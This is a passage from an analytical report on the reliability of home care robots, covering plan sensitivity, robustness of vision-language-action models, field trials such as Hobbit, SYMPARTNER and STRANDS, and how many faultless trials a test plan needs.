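Whether 0.0052 is a small change depends on how much the estimate normally varies. Suppose the planner re-estimates the middle edge every evening, and its estimates follow a bell curve around 0.97. If their standard deviation is 0.002, the estimate falls below 0.9648 less than twice a year. If it is 0.005, this happens about once a week. A noisier sensor could therefore make the robot switch doors often, even if the average reading stayed the same.

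The detour makes little difference to the planner's score. If the hall is really as good as ever, it causes about one additional failed delivery in 200 evenings. But the score leaves out how it feels when a robot comes through the wrong door, and the risk that she will trip while getting out of its way. One remedy is to make the robot keep its usual route unless another is better by a set margin.

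### Counting the difference between two plans

An engineer who replays hundreds of evenings needs a number for how much each plan changed. Fox and colleagues count the actions that occur in only one of the two plans:

D(P, Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

Here P \ Q stands for the actions in plan P that plan Q lacks. Repeated actions count separately, so a plan with two reminders is at distance 1 from the same plan with one. The order of the actions does not affect the distance.

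The medicine robot's usual plan has five actions: collect the dose, drive along each of the three hall edges and give the reminder. The living-room plan has four, because it replaces the three hall edges with two others. Three actions occur only in the first plan and two only in the second, so the distance is 5. If the slipped mat makes the planner drop only the reminder from the usual plan, one action differs and the distance is 1.

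By this measure, a mostly harmless detour is five times as large a change as a missed reminder. The measure is useful for finding evenings on which something changed, but not for ranking them by harm. To address this, an operator could list the few actions that must not disappear from the plan, such as reminders and calls for help, and count changes to those separately.

Ignoring the order can hide a change as well. If the robot announces the dose before collecting it instead of after delivering it, the distance is 0, although she may have forgotten the announcement by the time the tablet arrives. Another method finds the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, then counts the actions left over in each plan. With this method, the early announcement gives a distance of 2.

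Both counts also depend on how finely the software divides the work. If the installer splits every edge in two, the detour's distance doubles to 10 even though the robot moves exactly as before. It therefore makes sense to compare distances for one robot before and after an update, but not between robots from two manufacturers.

### Hard thresholds

Two nearly tied routes have about the same planner score, but a threshold can separate very different actions, such as calling an ambulance and doing nothing.

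For *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*, Rajamäki and Helin interviewed five people in Finland in early 2022, including a nurse, an older person's relative and the head of a robotics company. The company head thought the real ethical question was where to set thresholds. A robot that needs too much evidence before it treats something as a medical emergency may ignore a patient who needs help, while one that needs too little will keep reacting to false emergencies and become useless.

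A small change in input can also change the plan when an estimate is close to the threshold. Suppose the medicine robot calls the daughter when its estimated probability of a fall reaches 0.80. A lamp left on may move the estimate from 0.79 to 0.81 and cause a call, even though the woman is doing the same thing as the evening before. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces the number of calls, but evenings that score 0.84 or 0.86 will then have the same problem.

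The York planner also has thresholds. In the 2022 version, each edge has one of a few risk levels, each with a fixed set of probabilities. A gradual change in a sensor might have no effect for months, until it moves an edge to the next level and the probabilities jump. An engineer who tested only small changes could wrongly conclude that the plan was insensitive to that sensor.

The robot also stops when its chance of a safe next move falls below 0.9. It can then ask the person to move out of its way. Hamilton and colleagues simulated 25,000 missions at each of eleven levels of unpredictability in the person's movements. With a fully predictable person, the robot completed 99.8% of missions, but it asked the person to move in 45% of them. With a fully unpredictable person, it completed 88.5%.

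Repeated requests were most common when the person was in the middle of the home, because they could leave in several directions and the risk stayed too high for the robot to move. The researchers expect that a lower threshold would make the robot move more often but also fail more often. Their simulation assumed that the person would cooperate. The woman with the walking frame might find it hard to get out of the way several times in one evening, and she risks falling each time.

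### Errors that build up over a task

A change that barely affects each step can still ruin a long task. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. An engineer who tested the steps one by one might dismiss that one-point loss.

Errors in position can accumulate in the same way. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree is 14 centimetres off course after eight metres, which may be more than the clearance on either side of a bedroom door. The planner might then classify an open doorway as blocked and plan another route. Matching laser readings to the map normally corrects the error long before it grows this large, but only while the map is accurate.

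*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. Five of the six did worst on the set of long tasks. For example, the model π0.5 succeeded on 91% of the long tasks and about 98% of the shorter ones. This pattern is consistent with errors building up, but success rates alone cannot show whether the failures came from planning, movement or poor recovery after a mistake.

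### When the robot's actions change its own data

Some robots learn a household's habits and act on them. Their actions then change those habits, so later training data partly reflect the robot's own behaviour. Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take her tablet, and each week it sets the reminder to the average time she took the tablet the week before. If she takes it five minutes after the reminder on average, the reminder will move five minutes later every week. The previous week's data will seem to justify each change, but after twelve weeks the reminder will be an hour late.

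In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) measured the effects of such feedback. They studied robots that put household objects where they expect people to want them, for instance by setting out a cereal bowl before breakfast. Researchers usually test these robots offline, by comparing their predictions with a fixed record of what people did. Patel and Chernova instead had robots act in three simulated households over several weeks, using two existing methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK. A language model simulated the person, who could accept what the robot had done, undo it or move the object elsewhere. Every five days the researchers retrained the robots on all the data so far, including the effects of the robots' own actions.

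Patel and Chernova scored the robots with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a robot takes unwanted actions or misses wanted ones. SLaTe-PRO's score fell from 0.634 offline to 0.216 in the simulated households, and STREAK's fell from 0.677 to 0.002. With STREAK, people had to do 159.9% more actions than they would have without a robot, because they had to undo its work. Results also varied greatly between households, and the researchers conclude that the methods' errors compounded instead of levelling off.

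The simulated person's behaviour had a large effect on these figures. With a scripted person who mostly kept to the usual routine, STREAK saved 20.3% of actions, although its F1 score was only 0.296. The study does not separate the damage done by retraining from the damage done by people reacting to mistakes, but it does show that a good offline score is weak evidence of how well a robot will perform when its actions change the household it is learning from.

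Removing the robot's mistakes from the training data, leaving only the person's actions and the robot actions the person had accepted, reduced the net saving by 14.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the cleaned data was less like the household, which still contained the mistakes. Their own method, GAP, infers what the person is trying to do and avoids repeating an action the person has just rejected. It saved 17.7% of actions when a language model played the person and 30.8% when the person was scripted, but no real household took part.

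### Reworded instructions

The route calculation works because the planner has a score for each route. A vision-language-action model usually produces movements directly, with no list of alternatives to compare, so researchers measure its sensitivity by changing an input and counting how often the robot still succeeds.

Changing a single word in an instruction can determine whether a robot completes the task. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" or "fire up the stove", but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove" and 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another case, writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised success by 44 percentage points.

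Watts and Cui were looking for such pairs, so these examples are not typical. They tested hundreds of pairs without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a difference between 100% and 2%, with 50 runs of each phrase, is too large to be due to chance.

Tests with less selective rewording also find large drops. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded on 96.5% to 98.1% of standard tasks, but on only 51% to 82% when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that other models fell from 97–99% to 46–76% on the same two kinds of test. Its own model, which separates language processing from movement control, scored lower than most of the others with the standard wording but dropped only from 91.4% to 81.1%, the highest score with the new wording.

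One explanation is that the models process the new wording correctly but act on it badly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a model still held information about the right task after processing a reworded instruction. Replacing a single internal feature passed to the part that controls movement raised success from 60% to 96%. A robot could therefore repeat a request back correctly and still carry it out wrongly, so asking it to confirm what it has heard is a limited safeguard.

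A model can also appear stable because it does not use its instructions. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording the instructions lowered the success of π0.5 on one-armed tasks by 19%, but lowered that of ACT, an older kind of model, by only 0.3%. ACT did about as well with random words, and the researchers suspect that it does not use the instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that several models relied less on language than expected and may have used cues from the scene.

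A test therefore needs some changes to the instruction that should change the plan and some that should not. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) uses "decision sensitivity" for changing the plan when it should change, and "decision invariance" for keeping it the same when it should not. For the medicine robot, "I'll take it later" and "I'll have it in a bit" should produce the same command. "I've had it" should produce a different command from "I'll have it", even though the wording is almost the same.

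Many robots use a language model to divide a task into steps and a separate controller to carry them out. Changing the language model can disrupt the controller, even if the new model's plans are sensible. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks. Replacing Anthropic's Fable 5 with Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro as the planner lowered the success rate from 39.2% to 32.5%. Keeping Fable 5 but rewording its instructions lowered the rate to 35.0%, a drop more than half as large. Both drops occurred with a controller trained on one level of instruction. Training on more varied language made the controller less sensitive to such changes.

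A fixed list of permitted actions can limit how much a changed input changes the plan. *MobiAgent* (2026) gave planners three equivalent wordings of each of four household tasks and counted the steps in the resulting plans. Its own planner chooses every step from a fixed catalogue of skills, so the number of steps does not depend on the wording. Step count is a crude measure, because two plans of equal length can contain entirely different actions. Plan distance would reveal more. The medicine robot's language model can choose from only three commands, so it cannot produce strange new plans, but it can still choose the wrong command.

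### Moved cameras

Moving a camera can reduce a robot's success more than rewording an instruction. Across the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, average success fell to 58% when the camera's viewpoint changed, but only to 95% when the lighting did. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) gives a likely reason. These models work from flat images without information about where the camera is, so they tend to learn movements that suit the camera positions used in training. Moving the camera changes where a cup appears in the image, while brightening the room does not.

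Tests on real robots show similar results, though there are fewer of them. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes trials with cameras in positions not used in training. On a headphone-stand task that needed fine alignment, a model trained on several camera views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts. A new training method raised this to 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, which is larger and easier to locate. A camera on the robot's wrist may also help, because LIBERO-Plus found that models with one performed better under changes of viewpoint than models that relied on an outside camera alone.

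A model may perform well when instructions are reworded but badly when the camera is moved. In Wang and colleagues' results, the model that did best with reworded instructions came third when the researchers changed the camera, the lighting and other physical conditions, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Six models are too few for a general rule, and only three of them had fully verified test set-ups. Even so, an operator should ask for separate results for each input that is likely to change in the home.

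None of these models controlled a care robot, and most of the tests used simulated arms at a table, so the percentages cannot predict how often the medicine robot would fail. Its operator can still use the method by collecting the phrases the woman uses about her tablet, in the morning and evening, and checking which command each one produces. The installer can tilt each camera by a few degrees and check that the fall detector still registers someone lying on the far side of the bed.

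## What field trials found when care robots left the laboratory

Changing one input at a time shows which changes would alter a robot's plan, but not how often those changes happen in someone's home. Finding that out requires leaving a robot in a home and recording what goes wrong. In the 2010s, three European research projects did this for long enough to publish reliability figures. They reported failed functions, hours out of service and how long a robot kept running, but not how often it changed its plan without good reason. Their figures are therefore better evidence of whether a robot worked at all than of whether its plans made sense.

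### Hobbit in eighteen homes

Hobbit is a wheeled robot with one arm, built to help older people stay at home by preventing falls and calling for help after one. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues (2016), in *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, describe a trial with 18 people who lived alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden. Each person had the robot for three weeks, for a total of 372 days. The participants, whose average age was 80, could use any function whenever they liked, whereas earlier studies had usually given people a fixed list of tasks.

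Users most valued the robot's ability to pick things up from the floor, which spares an unsteady person from bending down. This function worked without difficulty on only 18% of days.

The robot's logs show the same weakness. Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, in *Log Data Analysis of Long-Term Household Trials*, list the commands that each household gave. Across these lists, 543 of 592 commands to pick something up (92%) were recorded as cancelled. The software also recorded a cancellation when the user gave a new command before the robot had finished the old one, so this is not a failure rate. But the same rule applied to commands to go to a place, and only 36% of those were recorded as cancelled. A completed pick-up command also does not mean that the robot lifted anything.

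Navigation went much better. Vincze and colleagues report a "service rate" of over 98%, which users rated as sufficient. If that means completed trips, a robot making ten trips a day would still fail to complete one about every five days. Many homes had door thresholds as high as 25 millimetres, so the team laid ramps. Some Swedish doorways were only 60 centimetres wide, 4 centimetres wider than the robot. People also moved their chairs, so a fixed position for approaching a seated user did not stay correct.

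Participants' attachment to the robot weakened over the three weeks, mainly because of the technical problems. The robot was supposed to make them more confident about not falling, but their confidence did not improve measurably.

Bajones and colleagues found that their logs were unreliable because a bug sometimes stopped the logging completely without alerting anyone. By the time they noticed, the bug had affected 119 of 371 days. They recovered data for 36 of those days from debugging files but could not tell how complete the data were. An operator who finds a gap in a robot's log should therefore check whether the logger was running before concluding that the robot was inactive.

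### SYMPARTNER and the home where the robot worked 39% of the time

Gross, Scheidig and colleagues (2019), in *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment*, report on the German project SYMPARTNER. Its robot, which had no arm, greeted people in the morning, gave reminders and suggested activities such as a walk. Between January and June 2018, 20 people aged 62 to 94 who lived alone in the city of Erfurt took turns having one of two identical robots in their homes. Each test lasted about a week, including five full days without a technician on site.

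The robots spent 3,063 hours in the homes and were out of operation for 311 of them, so they were available about 90% of the time. Availability was 95% or higher in half the homes but only 39% in one, which accounted for about 30% of all the lost hours.

Most breakdowns came from failed docking at the charging station and from hardware problems. In one case, an uneven floor made the robot roll away from its station. A robot that had lost track of its position could not get back to recharge, so the resident had to push the 25-kilogram robot onto the station and restart it with a key. The woman in the medicine example, who walks with a frame, might be unable to do this, and the robot would then stay out of service until someone visited.

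Availability measures only whether the robot was running. To deliver a reminder, it also had to find the person, and in the 16 tests where the researchers analysed this, 620 of 798 searches (78%) succeeded. A search counted as successful only if the person confirmed by touching the robot. Searches failed mainly because furniture, such as the back of an armchair, hid the person, or because the person had gone out without the home's sensors detecting it. In the second case, the robot's state estimate wrongly placed the person at home, the opposite of the error caused by the slipped mattress mat, which made an occupied bed look empty.

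A reminder reaches someone only if the robot is running and the search succeeds. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.70, so about seven reminders in ten would reach someone who acknowledged them. This rough estimate is probably too low for people who were at home, but it is well below the 90% that a manufacturer might advertise.

The robots also had a lot of help. Before the trial, the team tested them in a model flat, in staff members' homes and for two days with an older volunteer. They excluded homes with thresholds too high for the robot. In each participant's home, they removed low obstacles from the robot's path and fixed or removed troublesome carpets. During the trial, they could log in remotely to restart a crashed program. Gross and colleagues add that most participants were patient, fairly comfortable with technology and keen for the project to succeed. Many were amused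 when the robot stopped and asked for help, but a frightened or confused person might not be.

### STRANDS and the length of a run

The third project, STRANDS, tested robots in offices and in a large care home in Vienna. In the care home, the robot guided visitors, showed the menu and the news on a touchscreen, and accompanied walking therapy. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, measured how long it could keep going. A run ended when the robot failed in a way it could not recover from, or when it needed an expert to do something that people on site could not easily do. The care-home results improved greatly between the first year and the second:

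| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 18 | 5 |
| Total running time | 499 hours | 656 hours |
| Mean run | 28 hours | 131 hours |
| Longest run | 7 days 3 hours | 15 days 6 hours |
| Share of permitted time spent on tasks | 39% | 54% |
| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 865 |
| Distance travelled | 27.9 km | 23.4 km |

Most of the 2014 failures came from the team's own software, parts of which crashed or got stuck waiting for each other. For 2015, the researchers rewrote the parts to depend on as few assumptions about each other as possible and to keep an error in one from spreading. The system monitored how often each part sent data and automatically restarted any that crashed or stopped sending. Most parts ran only when the robot needed them, which left fewer opportunities for errors. The team tested every part and the whole system on recorded data and in simulation. The mean run became almost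 five times as long, although none of these changes made the robot better at understanding its surroundings.

One long run accounts for much of that mean. The other four runs in 2015 averaged about 73 hours, or three days. Leaving out the longest run in 2014 as well gives an average of 19 hours, so the improvement was real, but a care home that expected five or six days between breakdowns would usually have had one sooner.

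A run also lasts much longer than the time between failures, because it continues if the robot recovers. When the robot got stuck, it tried a series of remedies, such as waiting and trying again, reversing the way it had come, or asking someone nearby for help. Hawes and colleagues counted 900 successful recoveries and 1,388 unsuccessful attempts across the 2015 care-home and office deployments, which together lasted 1,499 hours and contained seven runs. On average, the robots therefore recovered once every 100 minutes, and nearly 130 times per run. Those hours include time on the charging station, so problems were more frequent than this while the robots were moving.

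Many of the recoveries depended on people. If the robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut the power to its wheels, and it had to ask a passer-by to push it clear. That is reasonable in a care-home corridor, but in a private home at night the same robot might run for a much shorter time, because nobody would come to help.

Some runs ended even though the robot was working, as when a decorator switched one off in 2015. Of the other six runs that year, two ended because of bugs in the team's software and four because of faults in parts the team had not written or built. Across the 2015 deployments, most failures came from computer problems, such as those with USB drivers, power cables and the network. The longest office run lasted 28 days and ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, a fault that a firmware update later fixed.

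Hawes and colleagues point out that a robot can easily achieve a long run by doing nothing, so they also reported the share of time spent on tasks. Neither measure covers how well the robot did those tasks or its changes of plan, which it was designed to make. The robot recorded how long each trip took and whether the trip succeeded, and favoured routes with a good record at that time of day. A resident might have found a new route puzzling, but if the old one kept failing, the change was sound replanning.

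### Why a robot that passes its tests can fail in a home

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) uses the term "automation immaturity" for systems that fail frequently because they encounter situations or inputs beyond their capabilities. The evidence comes from 40 interviews with people who develop, use or regulate AI in English healthcare, mostly software that interprets medical images, so it does not show how common the problem is in care robots. One interviewee asked whether a system that performs well in one setting would do so with a different population. On this view, maturity depends on where a system is used as well as on the system itself. This fits the trials well. The two SYMPARTNER robots were identical, but their results ranged from 39% to 99% between flats in the same city.

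Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens in a home. After the SYMPARTNER trial, Gross and colleagues still listed moved furniture, frequent visitors and very narrow gaps as unsolved problems. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese trial with problems that would be hard to predict. An 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease was given a small talking robot. She wanted to hug it, and it eventually fell and its neck broke. She sometimes unplugged the router. The software also ran out of memory, because the manufacturer had designed the robot for hobbyists and not for months of continuous use.

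Solving these problems took about three months. The researchers attached the robot to a bedside table, hid the router behind the television and stabilised the software. They then placed robots with five other people for 7 to 20 weeks, and none of the robots had a fault.

Even so, the robots often responded to the wrong thing. The researchers checked 114 randomly chosen recordings and found that 64% contained sound from a television. Answering a television is harmless for a companion robot, but if the medicine robot did the same, it could log an actor's "no, thank you" as a refused dose. Researchers may also learn little about a user from a working robot. One participant spent 58 days in hospital after a mild stroke, and the researchers found out only after the trial, although the log contained no valid speech for that period.

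Testing functions one at a time misses the ways they interfere with each other. When people reached for Hobbit's touchscreen, the robot often registered the movement as a beckoning gesture, which meant a request to come closer. It also sometimes set off for the charging station while the user was playing a game on its screen. The installer of a care robot should therefore leave every function switched on for several days, including those the person rarely uses.

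Expert help can also hide how immature a robot is. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot that led conversations with people with dementia at several sites. The quality of the conversations depended heavily on caregivers, who prepared the residents, interpreted their behaviour and stepped in when necessary. This may be a good way to use a robot, but a facility with fewer staff should not expect the same results.

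A trial can count such help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues advise teams to plan from the start to log missed dockings, network drops, clock drift and how long each recovery takes. An operator could also log every push, restart and remote login, and who did it. A fault that a technician fixes in two minutes could take the robot out of service for the evening if the daughter lives an hour away.

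Several teams achieved reliability by limiting what the robot or the household could do. STRANDS marked parts of the building as forbidden to the robot, SYMPARTNER removed carpets, and the Osaka robot could no longer be hugged. These precautions are sensible, but the results apply only while they remain in place. The inventory of changes should therefore include new rugs as well as new sensors.

### What recent deployments measured and left out

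*A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2023 to 2025, which usually measured acceptability, usability and engagement. Few measured health outcomes with validated methods. Many were short, and many had no comparison that could separate the effect of the foundation model from that of the rest of the robot. The survey also found a lack of research on reliability, including conversations that break down and facts that the model invents.

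A trial in Paris is unusually informative because it counted a robot's errors before and after it got a language model. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ARI, a humanoid robot on wheels, at a day hospital for older people in 2023. Patients could ask it about appointments, for example, or the way to the toilets. With its original software, which relied largely on rules and stored replies, the robot gave a relevant and coherent answer in 9 of 36 exchanges (25%). With the language model, it did so in 70 of 94 (74.5%).

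The types of error changed as well. The share of exchanges in which the robot failed to understand fell from 47% to 17%, and inappropriate replies fell from 36% to 15%. Technical errors, such as a frozen screen or lost sound, stayed at about 11%. In 15% of exchanges, the robot made a new error by stopping in the middle of a reply. It told one patient, "The toilets are on your left as you come out of".

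The language model probably caused much of the improvement, but the study cannot show exactly how much because different people took part before and after the change, and the team improved other software at the same time. A researcher was in the room throughout. The analysis left out 13 of the 41 people recruited, some because the robot malfunctioned during their session, so the true rate of technical errors was probably higher than 11%.

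The project's later results also suggest that the language model was only part of the explanation. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette et al., 2025) reports ratings from 97 patients and relatives over a year. The usability score, out of 100, rose from 47.9 to 57.4 in the round that introduced the language model and to 69.3 in the next, so more than half of the gain came after the robot already had the model.

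There are fewer figures from homes. In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot led mental exercises for people with dementia in nine homes for a week, without supervision. Participants completed 31 sessions, and six of the nine households reached the usual target of two a week. Technical problems, more than a lack of motivation, often kept people from doing more. Larger trials may not focus on reliability. *A randomized pilot study evaluating socially assistive robot effects on patient engagement* (Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 229 surgical patients, but its main outcomes were engagement and patients' ratings of their care.

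Home robots with arms have even less evidence behind them. Robbie, the robot that reminds a New Hampshire man to exercise, is a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with an arm. A university laboratory is piloting it in the couple's flat. The Associated Press article says the robot also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water, but gives no failure rates. Searches found no home trial from 2025 or 2026 that could update Hobbit's 18%.

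The wider literature suggests that failures are common but doesn't show how often they occur. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in which people used robots in real homes. Poor robot performance was the most common barrier, reported in 23 of the studies. The causes included malfunctions, misheard speech, lost connections and trouble getting around. Eight studies reported difficulties with the size or layout of the home, and five with objects such as carpets, cables and doorsteps. These numbers count studies that mention a problem, so a study with a single failure counts the same as one with three months of daily breakdowns.

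Most of the 39 studies had fewer than 20 participants, and only a few lasted longer than three months. In one to three weeks, a robot may encounter a moved chair or a network fault, but it is unlikely to encounter a worn mattress mat, a new version of the care-record software or the retirement of its language model. The trials therefore mainly show how mature a robot was when it arrived, and they reveal little about how its performance would have drifted over two years.

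### Which of the old failures newer models address

A manufacturer could reasonably object that Hobbit, STRANDS and SYMPARTNER are obsolete, since their robots predate modern language models and Hobbit's hardware cost only €16,000. The objection is right for some of the failures. The Paris results show that a language model can greatly reduce misunderstandings, even when the project hosts it on its own servers. SYMPARTNER had no voice control, partly because participants did not want a company's cloud service to process their speech. A locally hosted model can now process it instead. Newer vision models should also be better at telling a beckoning hand from one reaching for a screen.

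Hobbit's 18% is probably out of date as well, since robots have become much better at recognising and grasping objects. No one knows how much better they would do on an older person's floor. Newer robot models still have trouble when conditions change, as the tests with moved cameras showed.

Better models do little to prevent most of the faults that took the older robots out of service. A robot can understand every word its user says and still fail to dock on a sloping floor, get stuck on a carpet or stop because of a loose power cable. Technical errors in Paris stayed at 11%, which also suggests this. No camera can see a person through an armchair, but a better planner might drive the robot round it to look again.

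Newer models also bring failures that the older robots could not have had. A reply can break off halfway, which could be worse than no reply if the missing half contains the medication dose. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an unplugged router can stop the robot from understanding speech, and the vendor can change the model while the robot is in use. SYMPARTNER's robot used a touchscreen and no cloud speech recognition, so it had neither problem.

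Failure rates from the old trials are therefore a poor guide to how often a new robot will fail, but the faults they found are still worth testing for. Before accepting a robot, an operator can unplug the router, move the armchair, lay a rug, leave the television on and invite visitors, with every function running. The manufacturer should also be able to supply results for each home in its trials, including how often the robot had to be rescued, because an average of 90% would not have shown that one person's robot worked 39% of the time.

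## Deciding how much testing is enough

An operator learns more from each home's results than from an average, but still can't tell from them whether the robot has been tested enough. How much testing is enough depends on the function. A household can probably live with a medicine robot that takes an odd route one evening in 20, but nobody should accept a robot that misses one fall in 20.

The operator, usually with the manufacturer, states the conditions of use, ranks the hazards, sets a required success rate for each function, chooses the test conditions and fixes the pass criteria. Testing comes last because people who have seen the results are tempted to set the pass mark just below them.

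### Conditions, hazards and pass criteria

The inventory of data sources can supply most of the conditions of use. For the medicine robot, these might include a woman who walks with a frame, a dim hall after eight in the evening, two routes, a particular version of the mat's software and a version of the language model identified by date. Tests under these conditions don't show how the robot would perform in a house with a dog.

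*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar list for medical AI, made up of the situations most likely to matter for one task. Each situation is specific enough to turn into a few numerical tests. The example for a pharmacy chatbot includes conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, typing errors, drug interactions and questions about drugs that do not exist.

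Few developers seem to work this way. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 foundation models for biomedical use and found no robustness tests at all for 31.4% of them. Another third had performed consistently on several datasets, but this is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Only 9.8% had results from an external site, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. These models handle medical text, images and records, so the figures don't describe care robots, but a supplier could build such a model into a robot.

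The operator can rank the hazards by the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bases the required dependability of a safety function on these three criteria. The possibility of avoidance matters most for frail users, such as the woman in the example.

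A required success rate is easier to judge when stated as failures per year. If a robot gives one medication reminder each evening, a 99% success rate allows three or four missed reminders a year, and 99.9% allows about one every three years. Whether three or four a year is acceptable depends on the drug, so a doctor or pharmacist should decide.

The pass criteria then define what counts as a trial and as a success. A reminder might count only if it reaches her between 8:00 and 8:15 and nobody has pushed, restarted or remotely corrected the robot that evening. Without a written rule, an engineer could later dismiss a failure because "the chair was in an unusual place".

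### How many faultless trials

Suppose a function succeeds with probability R in each trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all succeed is then Rⁿ. The operator wants n to be large enough that a robot with a success rate of only R, or worse, would rarely get through without a failure. If C is the required confidence, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

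n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the formula gives 298.1, so the robot needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing three by the permitted failure rate closely approximates the number of trials needed.

With invented requirements for the medicine robot, the numbers look like this:

| Function | What a failure could cause | Required success rate | Faultless trials at 95% confidence |
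|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting | A confusing reply | 90% | 29 |
| Keeping to the usual route when it is clear | A fright, possibly a trip | 95% | 59 |
| Giving the reminder | A missed dose | 99% | 299 |
| Calling for help after a fall | Hours on the floor | 99% | 299 |
| Bringing the right dose | Poisoning | 99.9% | 2,995 |

The 95% means that a robot whose true success rate is 99% or lower has at most a 5% chance of passing. People often misread it as the chance that a robot that passes is reliable enough.

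That protection disappears if the tester starts again after every failure. A robot with a success rate of exactly 99% passes about one attempt in 20, so with 14 attempts it has roughly an even chance of passing at least once. Starting again is legitimate if the manufacturer has fixed the fault, because the new test is of a different robot, but the report should still list the failed attempts.

The rule can also reject robots that exceed the requirement. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the requirement allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester can allow one failure by planning 473 trials instead, but must choose that plan before starting.

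For faults that can occur at any time, such as a crash, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant average rate, with a mean time between failures of m hours, the chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−T/m). Setting this to 5% gives T = m × ln(20), or about 3m. Demonstrating a mean of 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, which is 125 days of continuous operation for one robot.

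The tester also has to decide which hours count. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) describe a four-legged inspection robot that spent 49 days at a test facility. They report a mean of 78 hours between interventions, excluding minor ones. But the robot spent only 13 hours on missions and needed 13 non-minor interventions, or one per mission hour. A care robot that spends most of the day on its charger could look similarly dependable if its idle hours were counted.

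### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats every trial as independent. If an installer runs 299 reminders in one afternoon, with the same room, light and person in bed, a fault that depends on the light will appear either every time or never, so the 299 reminders count as only one trial for that fault.

Spreading the trials over several homes helps, but less than one might expect from the total number of trials. One reminder each evening in ten homes gives 300 trials in a month. If a robot's success depends mainly on the home, as it did for one of the SYMPARTNER robots, the tester has a sample of ten. If none of the ten homes has a problem, the tester can be 95% confident only that no more than about 26% of all homes would have one. Showing with the same confidence that at least 95% of homes are free of the problem would take 59 homes, all without it.

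Failures also come in groups over time. Staniaszek and colleagues found that interventions on their robot tended to cluster, probably because one configuration or hardware problem caused several failures. Two weeks without an intervention may therefore only be a gap between clusters.

The other assumptions are that the conditions and the software stay the same. A success rate applies only to the robot with the data sources used in testing, so 299 faultless reminders with the old mat are no evidence of how the robot will perform with a new one. Suppose the robot succeeds on 99.9% of evenings under the tested conditions, but on only 80% of evenings when a visiting carer puts a thicker cover on the mattress. If the carer does this one evening in ten, the overall success rate falls to 97.9%, and missed reminders rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 48.

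A change need not invalidate every earlier test result. A new mat has no effect on how the robot docks, so the docking trials still count, provided the inventory correctly lists what depends on the mat. A hosted language model is harder to test because its vendor may change it during the test without telling anyone. The tester can use a dated version where the vendor offers one, and repeat a fixed set of requests each week to check whether the replies have changed. Whoever approves an announced update decides how much to retest.

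Some care staff would like a running-in period in which the manufacturer finds and corrects a robot's problems. This is sensible, but evenings before the last correction are part of development and should not count towards the 299.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

Even when all the assumptions hold, a high test score may not show which model will work in a home. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but have learned to do so in different ways.

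Researchers trained groups of models that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to set a model's starting values. Within each group, the models scored almost the same on standard tests but diverged on tests that resembled deployment. One group diagnosed diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

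A fall detector could have the same problem. One version might have learned to detect a body at floor level, and another a sudden stop in movement. Both would detect a volunteer who drops to a mat and lies still. If the woman slides slowly out of bed and keeps trying to get up, only the first version would raise the alarm. The manufacturer could switch from one version to the other by retraining on the same data, and the test score would not change.

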